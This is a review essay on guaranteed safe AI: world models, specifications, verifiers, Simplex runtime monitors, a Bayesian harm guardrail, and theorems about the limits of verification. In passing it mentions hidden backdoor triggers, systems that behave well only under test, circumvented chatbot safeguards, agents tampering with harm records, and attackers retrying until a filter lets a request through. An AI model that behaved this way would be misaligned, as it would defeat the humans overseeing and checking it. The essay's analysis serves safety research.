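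Tegmark and Omohundro propose basing the model on physics, which would put it at level 4 but require an immense amount of computation. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that today's theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can forbid a system from leaving those conditions. This is a reasonable answer to Goertzel, but a limitation they mention in a footnote seems more serious. Even with a perfect theory of physics, nobody could determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans without detailed facts about human cells, which have to come from observation.

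People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence, and they doubt that it could also be interpretable. They suggest modelling people nondeterministically instead, which keeps the model interpretable. But unless someone can justify a narrower class of possible behaviours, a self-driving car would have to allow for a child behind every parked vehicle and would be unable to move through traffic.

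They have two further answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system can carry out a dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough for planning, in which case people could also model it accurately enough. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the system needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it might choose. The second is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down.

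### Specifications from level 0 to level 7

The scale for specifications starts at level 0, where there is no specification. At level 1, people judge the system's behaviour by intuition. A level 2 specification is written in ordinary language, such as "do not give harmful advice", and another AI system interprets it. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. A level 4 specification might be a logical rule that a car must not hit a pedestrian, with a neural network determining what counts as a pedestrian. At level 5, AI systems write the specification in parts and people audit every part. Level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand, and level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in every context.

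Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish a specification from a reward, the score that developers train many AI systems to maximise. A reward can be unbounded, so a trading system rewarded for profit always has an incentive to seek more, if necessary through extreme actions. To relieve this pressure, Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system can satisfy its specification completely. A self-driving car, for example, meets its specification once the chance of a collision is below the agreed limit, and does not need to reduce it further. This matters because any formal measure of harm is likely to be a proxy. It may match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it when a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

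A threshold allows a system to stop raising its score, and the formal definition supplies one by fixing which values are acceptable. A bound alone is not enough, because a score can keep rising without ever reaching it. If x is profit in pounds, for example, the score 1 − 1/x rises with every extra pound but never reaches 1. Even with a threshold, the car still has a task to do, and pressure to arrive sooner could push it towards any dangerous behaviour that the specification fails to exclude.

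Specifications can also express things that ordinary rewards usually cannot, including claims about what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues use such claims to tentatively define an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an AI system chooses a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.4 on a scale of wellbeing from 0 to 1, and another treatment would have led to 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the choice caused harm. If the patient was very ill and the default is 0.3, it did not. Whether a choice counts as harm can therefore depend on who sets the default. Dalrymple gives an example specification that limits the chance of injuring someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing, but doing nothing is also dangerous in a car moving at motorway speed.

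Another option is to infer people's preferences from data, but most kinds of data fit more than one set of preferences, even in unlimited quantities. Stuart Russell's agenda, one of the seven that Dalrymple and colleagues name, treats learning preferences as a cooperative game in which the human and the AI share a goal that only the human knows, so the AI has a reason to ask and listen. A proof about the game would still need an assumption about how people's behaviour reveals their preferences.

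Safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for one of its parts, so Seshia and colleagues recommended specifying the vehicle and not its camera. The rule "keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" does not mention the camera, but it shows which of the camera's mistakes matter. Mistaking a bin for a child 200 metres away is harmless, while missing a child 20 metres away could be fatal. Seshia and colleagues suggested that an approximate specification, inferred from behaviour, would be enough for testing a component like the camera.

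However, a proof about the whole car needs some claim about what the camera detects. Engineers can work out from the distance rule what that claim has to be, perhaps that the camera detects every obstacle within 60 metres, but the rule doesn't help them prove it. There is no similarly simple rule for a chatbot, because whether its advice is harmful depends on what happens to the person who follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

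### Verifiers from level 0 to level 10

Level 0 provides no quantitative assurance. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised trials to automated tools that use the system's internal states to search for failures. A level 6 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and level 7 adds a search that starts where failures seem most likely. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the verifier has covered at any given time. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be zero if it finds a complete proof. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

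According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. For example, a level 7 verifier with a million driving scenarios to examine will eventually get through them all, but a level 8 verifier can also report after an hour that it has covered 900,000. That count is useful, but it is little help in estimating the chance of an accident if the dangerous scenarios are among the other 100,000. A regulator would presumably want a number for that chance, which the verifier gives only at level 9 and above.

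The framework's boundary is not entirely clear, because Definition 3.1 also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", one that becomes correct as computation increases without limit. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 already provide that. Dalrymple widened the Safeguarded AI programme from sound bounds to levels 7 to 9, and counted level 7 as a guaranteed safe method. So a system could qualify as "guaranteed safe" even if nobody knew how far its current risk estimate was from the truth. Most people would probably expect "guaranteed" to mean level 9.

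Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, even though level 10 is the highest, because people can read the checker instead of the proof, and a checker can be only a few hundred lines long.

Finding the proofs takes the most work, since even simple properties of software have needed specialised experts. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training AI systems to do it. Such a system would study only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover, so it would have little knowledge of the outside world to misuse. Their training method comes from Christian Szegedy. One model translates informal mathematics into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and both learn from the proofs that pass the checker.

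### A self-driving car with a monitor and a backup

Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. For a self-driving car, the goal is to meet a full specification in a stated set of driving scenarios and a smaller core specification everywhere else.

The full specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others. For example, avoiding a pedestrian might outrank staying in lane. Each rule can have whatever mathematical form suits it, so the rulebook could contain a logical formula about stopping at a red light, a limit on the probability of a collision and a penalty for uncomfortable braking.

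The world model describes the scenarios, including the car's other components, nearby people and vehicles and how they behave, the road layout, the weather, the time of day and what the passengers want. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to be largely probabilistic, with experts writing some parts and software learning others from data. The AI system itself uses neural networks to perceive the road, predict what others will do, plan a route and control the car.

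None of the eight outlines includes a verifier. This is a substantial gap, because the verifier is what would distinguish these designs from careful engineering with a good simulator. Elsewhere, the paper recommends splitting the main claim into smaller ones about each component. For the car, these might be that the cameras detect every obstacle within 60 metres, that the planner keeps the required gap from every detected obstacle, and that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². Together they would imply that the car does not hit a stationary obstacle. An existing prover could prove the claim about the planner. The claim about the cameras would likely be a probability estimated from data, and the guarantee for the whole car could not be firmer than that estimate.

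During the drive, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, the car cannot just switch off its controller, so a backup must bring it to a safe state. The backup needs a less demanding specification, perhaps only to stop without hitting anything, and a world model with weaker assumptions, such as that the brakes can decelerate the car at 3 m/s² or more.

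The backup also has to take over in time. On the wet road described earlier, even a perfect backup could not have stopped the car, because the car had kept only the gap needed on a dry road. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that predict problems and act before they occur. The main controller could also keep enough distance for the backup to succeed at any moment. Proofs about backup controllers typically have to establish this condition.

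They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. A simple calculation in the paper shows why this helps. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, then the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 96.5% for an hour and 99.4% for ten minutes, so a long guarantee requires a very accurate model. The remaining 3.5% for the hour is not the chance of a crash, since a car can be safe even when its model is wrong.

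### The case against testing alone

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that no amount of testing can provide enough confidence in a dangerous AI system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. The worst case may be a system that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Dalrymple adds that users can build AI models into larger programs, which creates far more situations than any set of test questions could cover.

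Tests can support numerical claims under favourable conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even that is optimistic, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have about a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same, so it may no longer hold if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

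Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also expect verification to be cheaper than testing in the long run, because developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new system but could reuse specifications and proof methods. Outsiders could inspect and challenge a published specification, and rival companies or countries could check each other's certificates without needing much trust.

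The best reply to these arguments is that a proof still depends on testing. The testing moves from the AI system to the world model, because only observation can show that the model fits the world. The aggressive drivers who invalidate the road test would also invalidate a traffic model based on the same roads. Wing's worry about circular assumptions applies too, because if the data behind the world model have the same gaps as the data behind the AI system, the proof will inherit them.

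The benefit of moving the tests from the AI system to the world model depends on whether the model is simpler than the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Something similar may be true of an electricity grid, because engineers know its physics. It seems less likely for a general-purpose assistant, whose world model would have to include the people it talks to. Proof has a clearer advantage over testing when a system has hidden triggers or behaves well only under test, because a proof covers every input that the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues still recommend funding evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke unsafe behaviour, alongside the more ambitious work, since nobody knows which methods will be ready when dangerous systems arrive.

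## Theorems about the gap between model and world

The simplest theorem about carrying a guarantee from a model to the world is Dalrymple and colleagues' bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the largest chance that the model is wrong at any one of n steps. The bound comes from multiplying the probabilities that the model is right at each step.

If the world stays within what the model allows at every step, the real system behaves as the proof requires. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. Given that, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². By the same reasoning, it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

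The guarantee shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. A model with a per-step error of ε = 0.001 sounds accurate, but over 1,000 steps the guarantee falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Keeping it at 99% over 10,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. As a rule of thumb, the chance of losing the guarantee over n steps is at most n times ε.

The errors don't have to be independent, but ε has to hold at every step, whatever has happened before, and not just on average. A model that goes wrong exactly once in every 1,000 steps, at an unpredictable moment, has an average error rate of 0.001 but is never right for all 1,000 steps. If errors come in clusters, the true chance of success can be much higher than the bound, because the same number of errors affects fewer journeys. For example, rain lasts for hours, so a braking model that is wrong now because of rain will probably be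 wrong for the next thousand steps.

### Where a value for ε could come from

Dalrymple and colleagues offer the calculation as a very simple example and do not explain how to find ε. The obvious method is to compare the model with recorded observations. By the same rule that gave the earlier figure of three million failure-free miles, m independent steps without an error put ε below 3/m with 95% confidence. For a 99% guarantee over n steps, ε has to be about 0.01/n, so m has to be about 300 times n. A guarantee for one year of driving would require 300 years of recorded driving without a model error.

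A fleet of 3,600 cars could collect that in a month. But if those cars had no crashes, the same records would directly support the same claim about crashes, without a proof. The proof is useful when the software changes, because the measurements of brakes and roads still apply to the new version and the crash-free years don't.

Even this depends on the new software encountering the same kinds of situation as the old. A planner that searches a model for the fastest route may well find the places where the model is too optimistic, so ε can rise just because a more capable system is using the model. Experiments with learned world models have tried to measure such errors. Unprecedented situations have no records to count, so someone has to estimate ε by judgement.

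### Sound abstractions and imprecise probability

Another way to get a small ε is to over-approximate, making the model's predictions less specific. For example, a model that predicts a range for a car's speed will be wrong much less often than one that predicts the speed to the nearest millimetre per second.

Dalrymple and colleagues call the ideal case a sound abstraction. The real system changes state according to a rule f, and the model changes simplified states according to its own rule g. A relation a links each real state to the simplified states that can stand for it. The abstraction is sound if every result of taking a real step and then simplifying is also a possible result of simplifying first and then taking a model step.

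Suppose a model records a car's speed in whole metres per second, rounded up, and the car brakes for one second at somewhere between 3 and 8 m/s². A recorded speed of 20 means the real speed is above 19 and at most 20. After braking, the real speed is above 11 and at most 17, which the model records as 12 to 17. A rule that maps 20 to the whole range from 12 to 17 is sound because it covers every possible result, while a rule that maps 20 only to 15 is more precise but unsound.

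If the match holds for one step from every state, it holds for any number of steps, so every real run has a counterpart in the model. A proof that no run of the model reaches a dangerous state then applies to the real system, provided that simplified states are classed as dangerous whenever any real state they represent is dangerous. This argument doesn't use ε. However, the rule f is also mathematical. A proof can show that a simple braking model soundly abstracts a detailed one with tyres and suspension, but only measurement can show that the detailed model describes the car.

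Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses over-approximation to answer the objection that no model is good enough to support a guarantee. A model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. It can be accurate without being exact, and it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. Ammann's example of a successful abstraction is weaker than this argument requires. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that approximates the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Ammann says the result was good enough to beat most humans, but nobody had certified how far the springs' behavior could differ from the rubber's, so the abstraction was useful but not known to be sound.

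Imprecise probability lies between a single probability and complete agnosticism. Suppose a car crashes on one icy morning in ten and never on other mornings. If the model puts the chance of ice at exactly 1%, the risk on a given morning is 0.1%. If the modellers know only that ice has a chance between 1% and 5%, the risk is between 0.1% and 0.5%, and a sound verifier has to report 0.5%. If they leave ice nondeterministic, the proof has to allow for ice every morning, and the reported risk is 10%. Assuming less about the ice makes the model harder to falsify but the guarantee less useful.

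### Braking on an unknown surface

Suppose the model of the braking car, which assumed b = 5 and failed on the wet road, now assumes only that b is between 3 and 8 m/s², without assigning probabilities. The required gap grows as b falls, so the proof has to use 3, and at 20 m/s the gap rises from 42.8 m to about 70 m. The guarantee now holds in the rain. On a dry road with b = 8, the car would need only 27.5 m, so it keeps about 42.5 m more than necessary.

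The upper end of the range matters when the obstacle is another car. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The rear car needs 42.8 m to stop and the front car needs 40 m, so a gap of 2.8 m is enough. If each car's b can be anything from 3 to 8, the proof has to assume that the front car stops in 25 m and the rear car in 70 m, which makes the gap 45 m. That is a little over two seconds of driving, about what driving instructors recommend. Much of the increase comes from the rare case in which the front car is on a good surface and the rear car is on a bad one. A model that required both cars to be on the same surface would allow a shorter gap, but it would be wrong when only one of them is on a wet patch.

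A cautious model becomes impractical when it includes a behaviour that makes every useful action unsafe. With b as low as 1, the car needs 206 m. If the model allows b = 0, no gap is long enough. The proof method still works, but the only controller anyone can prove safe is one that never moves.

Critics had argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would take a molecular simulation of a whole human body. Ammann replies that a guarantee needs much less. A model would check every pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell. Each check would require simulating a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein could help with entry, the virus cannot infect a human.

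The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too. Ammann therefore suggests preparing an antibody against each flagged protein and refusing to synthesise a sequence only if no antibody works. He concedes that all this is too hard for current technology. Because the test covers only infection, a sequence that codes for a toxin could pass it, so a specification about harm would need more than this model.

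More knowledge can shrink the range again. A theorem in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) covers controllers that start with only an interval for some unknown parameter. If the manoeuvre that keeps the system safe also measures the parameter, the controller needs no separate experiments. It acts on a cautious estimate and tightens it over time. Over T rounds, its total performance loss, compared with a controller that knew the parameter, grows no faster than about √(T log T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem fits braking only partly, because a hard stop reveals b but gentle braking shows only that b is at least as large as the braking used. The value of b can also change at the next wet bend.

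### The black-box simplex architecture

With a Simplex design, researchers can prove a whole journey safe without predicting everything the controller will do, because the system can always switch to a safe fallback. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the original design to about 20 years earlier. That design pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simpler, verified baseline controller, and a decision module switches to the baseline while it can still keep the system safe. The difficulty is building a verified baseline, since there is no direct method for doing so when the physics is nonlinear.

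Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. Neither controller has to be correct, because the decision module checks a specific plan at every step. Take a car at 20 m/s that is 75 m from an obstacle, with b between 3 and 8 and a decision every 0.1 s. Each decision has five steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command, such as "accelerate".
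2. The baseline controller adds a backup plan to it: accelerate for 0.1 s, then brake to a stop and stay there.
3. The decision module checks the combined plan against the model in every case the model allows. With the weakest brakes, this plan takes 70 m. That fits into 75 m, so the module stores the plan in place of the old one. If the check fails or takes too long, it keeps the old plan.
4. The car carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module saves the rest.
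5. The car moves, and the cycle starts again from its new state.

The second decision to accelerate also passes. At the third, the car is about 71 m from the obstacle and the new plan would take 72.8 m, so the module rejects it. The next command in the stored plan is to brake, and the car does so in time.

The safety proof is a short induction. A plan is permanently safe if the system stays within its limits while following the plan and then repeating the last command forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. The system starts with such a plan, and the module replaces it only with another one, so a permanently safe plan is always available, however bad the two controllers are. The module only has to show that its next command is recoverable, meaning that a permanently safe plan still exists afterwards. Nobody has to predict what the advanced controller will do in an hour. For the car,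 the module checks about seven seconds of motion and relies on the fact that a parked car stays parked.

Ammann uses this design to answer the objection that guarantees will be tractable only over short periods, and describes checks that cover only the next two steps. Two steps are enough if someone has already worked out every state from which the backup can recover. Otherwise the check has to cover the backup plan to its end, as in the design by Mehmood and colleagues.

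A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the safety theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, that the advanced controller is never overruled if it proposes only recoverable commands and the other two components find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists.

They tested the design on simulated F-16s steered away from each other by neural networks built for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew with the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With the decision module set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft crossing the same circle came no closer than 1,500.5 feet and formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a test with 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots still reached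 their targets.

These tests show that the design tolerates bad controllers, but not that it tolerates a bad model, because the decision module checked the aircraft's plans with the same model that the simulation used as the world. For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also allowed for sensor noise and small disturbances, but they measured only the extra computing time, which was about two milliseconds. A decision module that assumed b = 5 would approve the fatal plan on the wet road. The design also needs a safe state to fall back on. A car can park and a plane can circle for a while, but a controller for a power grid cannot simply stop.

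### A Bayesian bound on harm

All these methods start from a model that somebody has chosen. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* what a system could guarantee if it had many candidate theories and did not know which was true. They compare this to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is correct. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the majority can outweigh the member who is right. Using the most pessimistic estimate avoids this, but a committee that took every far-fetched theory equally seriously would never approve anything.

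The Bayesian answer, as in Bengio's cautious scientist, is to weight theories by the evidence. A theory's weight is its prior probability before any data and its posterior probability afterwards. The cautious choice is the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted chance of harm. Bengio and colleagues proved that in the simplest case, where observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the chance of harm under this theory is at least as high as the true chance after enough data. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so it must predict at least as much harm. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, so a user can't tell whether the bound applies yet.

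An AI system that acts in the world changes what it observes, so its data are not independent draws. For that case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of 1% and a δ of 5%, this floor is 0.05%. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below the floor, then with probability at least 95% the true theory always stays in the set, so the highest risk that any theory in the set predicts is an upper bound on the true risk.

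Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. The first two predict no harm from an action, and the third predicts a 50% chance of it. The average risk is 0.05%, but with α = 0.0004 all three theories stay in the set, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 50% and blocks the action.

The bound assumes that one of the theories is exactly true and had a prior above zero. To choose α, someone also needs a lower limit on that prior, without knowing which theory is true. This seems to me the hardest condition to meet in an open-ended setting. A common kind of prior halves a theory's probability for every extra binary digit needed to write it down. A true theory that takes 100 digits would start at about 10⁻³⁰, and a guardrail cautious enough to keep it would also keep a huge number of absurd ones. If none of the theories is true, independent data still lead to the ones closest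 to the truth, but the theory that best predicts ordinary events may underestimate the probability of a rare disaster.

Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrail on a small gambling problem. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game "explodes", killing the agent, if a reward exceeds a threshold. All 1,024 possible reward rules were equally likely at first, so the assumption about the prior held by design. The guardrail rejected nearly everything when α was close to zero, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, the guardrail rejected little and the agent often died. In between, it did about as well as averaging over the rules. The theorem guarantees even 95% reliability here only if α is below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

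Even a guardrail with access to the true rule let the agent die often when it permitted any action with up to a 10% risk. If every action carried that risk, the chance of surviving 25 of them would be (1 − 0.1)²⁵, or about 7%.

The method has an unusual advantage against tampering. The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so averaging gives no reason to prefer the right one. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both, so it can block the first attempt at tampering with the records if that counts as harm under the right theory. Bengio and colleagues leave several practical problems open, including how to stop an agent from learning loopholes in a neural network that only approximates the posteriors.

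### Impossibility theorems

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out any guarantees for advanced AI. The theorems they cite limit what a verifier can work out even with a perfect description of the system, and don't address whether models fit the world.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof shows that such an algorithm could solve the halting problem of deciding whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing had proved impossible. Given any program, one can write a second that runs the first and then does something forbidden. The second program is unsafe exactly if the first finishes, so a perfect safety checker would reveal whether the first finishes.

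Rice's theorem limits what a verifier can decide about arbitrary systems, but a verifier that may answer "don't know" can still be sound, and a developer can refuse to deploy any system that gets that answer. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that the theorem applies to arbitrary AI systems and conclude that engineers should build systems for which this limit doesn't matter. Engineers can start from parts with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties, which yields infinitely many systems that come with proofs.

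Melo and colleagues also point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes its computation, so in principle someone could check every possible input. But 300 binary digits of input already allow more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. The researchers suggest a more practical method, a filter that judges each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless default. A network run in a loop, as in an AI agent, may never finish, so they propose a fixed limit on the number of steps. All this assumes a function that can recognise a bad output, and for outputs with consequences in the world, that function would need a world model.

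*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is "trusted" if people assume it is safe. It is an "AGI" if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

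Their proof uses a program that queries the AI system about whether the program itself always finishes. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. So the program does stop, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself can never give the correct answer.

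The result still holds under some weaker assumptions. In one version, the question is whether a program finishes within T steps, and the system needs almost T steps to answer what a human can settle with a short proof. In another, the system only has to give probabilities within 0.25 of the truth, but it always abstains on some program that finishes at least 99% of the time. Training it to handle one such program doesn't help, because the improved system always abstains on another.

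Panigrahy and Sharan state that their definitions are strict and that their examples are worst cases. The theorem matters little for guaranteed safe AI. "Safe" here means truthful, and the system stays truthful by declining to answer. It then no longer counts as AGI, because it has left unanswered a puzzle written specifically to defeat it. A human asked about a program that consults that same human would be in the same position. The theorem is closer to a practical problem when an AI system has to verify a successor that will rely on the same verifier, the difficulty Kumar's 2015 project addressed. Even then, a gatekeeper can refuse any successor it cannot verify.

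Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that no system can be both fully general and certifiably safe over time. For a fixed system, he combines Rice's theorem with one by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. It follows that no algorithm can settle every question about safety across all possible finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a single finite machine can be checked in principle, but shows that doing so is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which almost certainly means that the time needed grows exponentially.

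This answers Melo and colleagues only if someone needs a method that works for every question. A single proof can cover infinitely many configurations. For example, the theorem by Mitsch and colleagues about ground robots holds for any number of obstacles, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out a proof of it.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for systems that rewrite themselves, no algorithm can always tell whether the next change will preserve safety. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property "stays safe after the change". The proof assumes a rewriting rule that sometimes turns a safe system into an unsafe one. That assumption fails if the system adopts a change only after the change has been proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes avoids the theorem, but counts it as a loss of generality, since the system must forgo some safe improvements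 that it can't prove safe. The system also has to wait while each check runs. These are real drawbacks, but they don't make safe self-modification impossible.

Two further arguments in the paper depend on too narrow an idea of a verifier. One is that any verifier that finishes can inspect only finitely many inputs, so a changing system could pass every inspection and misbehave on other inputs. That is true of testing, but a proof can cover every input without trying any. Suppose a medical program's last line returns the smaller of its calculated dose and 50 milligrams. Reading that line is enough to prove that the program never recommends more than 50 milligrams. The proof would still hold if the rest of the program rewrote itself every night, as long as it could not change the last line.

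The other argument is that only an AGI could supervise another AGI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. A proof checker avoids this regress because it can stay a small, fixed program no matter how capable the system that wrote the proof is.

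## Arguments that open-ended environments defeat verification

Over-approximation and fallback plans protect a real system only if someone can write a model of its surroundings that is correct and specific enough to be useful. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can do this where AI systems would be most dangerous, for example in biology or in conversation with people. Philosophers and computer scientists had a similar argument about ordinary programs in the 1980s.

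### Fetzer's argument about physical computers

*Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguishes algorithms, which people can prove things about because they are logical structures, from programs, which cause physical events when they run on a machine. People learn about physical causes from experience, which never provides certainty. The philosopher James Fetzer therefore concluded that verification could not be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform, even in theory.

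One of Fetzer's targets was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who famously remarked that deductive reasoning can, in principle, derive every consequence of executing a program from its text. The logician Jon Barwise (1989) quoted the remark in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* without Hoare's phrase "in any given environment", and a mathematician wrote in to point out the omission. Barwise replied that if Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer was right and the proof is impossible. If Hoare meant a mathematical description of them, Barwise said, the proof is possible but only as useful as the description is accurate.

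In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of inventing the goal of absolute certainty about hardware. Fetzer replied that "absolute" verification, which is conclusive, applies only to abstract objects, and that physical machines allow only "relative" verification, which is not conclusive. He also mentioned cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight, and invited his critics to ride along and verify the new programs as they appeared.

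Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the claim that verifying real programs is impossible. A specification such as "the program stops or it doesn't" is true whatever happens, so every program on every machine meets it, and the proof takes one step. This argument is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer, because the specification rules nothing out. To prove that a real machine will not do some particular thing, the engineer has to assume something about physics.

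Barwise's own, more useful answer is to regard verification as applied mathematics, which always depends on how well a model fits the world. Fetzer's argument therefore counts against program verification no more than against astronomy. The verification researcher Lawrence Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that the argument works only against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary. The team behind the verified seL4 kernel still tests the code that its proof assumes is correct, the kernel's timing, and whether the interface does what people wanted. Paulson also explains why testing can't replace the proof. A short test drive reveals a lot about a car, but a program can work well in tests and still fail catastrophically under one very specific condition.

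Barwise thought the serious difficulty was modelling the computer's surroundings. People build computers and understand them well, so models of computers are unusually good. A model of the surroundings might have to include what a user believes about the program, what she wants and how quickly she can use a mouse. Compared with that, he wrote, modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake". Many bugs in finished software come from situations the designers didn't anticipate, and he worried about this most in uses such as air traffic control. Fetzer's argument doesn't justify giving up on verification, but the problem Barwise described remains.

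### What a proof about a model is worth

In 2024 the critic Andrew Dickson applied this problem to guaranteed safe AI. Nora Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes his view that any guarantees will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

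Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, and relies on over-approximation to make them hold in the real world.

Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software-testing library, had already raised similar doubts in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous" sound approximations are feasible. The approximation has to be non-vacuous because a model in which anything can happen is sound but proves nothing useful. General argument can't settle whether a useful model exists. Engineers have one for brakes, but nobody in this exchange offered one for human psychology.

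Hatfield-Dodds also remarked that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This point is weaker, because a guarantee can depend on conditions that still need checking. Even if a bridge is provably strong enough for 40-tonne lorries, it makes sense to check that the lorries weigh no more than that.

They also disagree about how strong the guarantees should be. Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates, but he thinks advocates are promising failure rates of 0%. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish an upper limit on the probability of failure, such as at most a 1% chance that part of a system will overheat. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise ask for quantitative guarantees. But Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that people who want to be sure an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons"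 must run only versions that provably obey those requirements. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro's paper much better than the later one by Dalrymple and colleagues.

Even so, a probability limit may offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a filter wrongly approves 1% of dangerous requests, and its errors are independent. An attacker who submits 300 dangerous requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Protecting against biological attacks therefore requires a limit far below 1%, or one that covers all of an attacker's attempts together.

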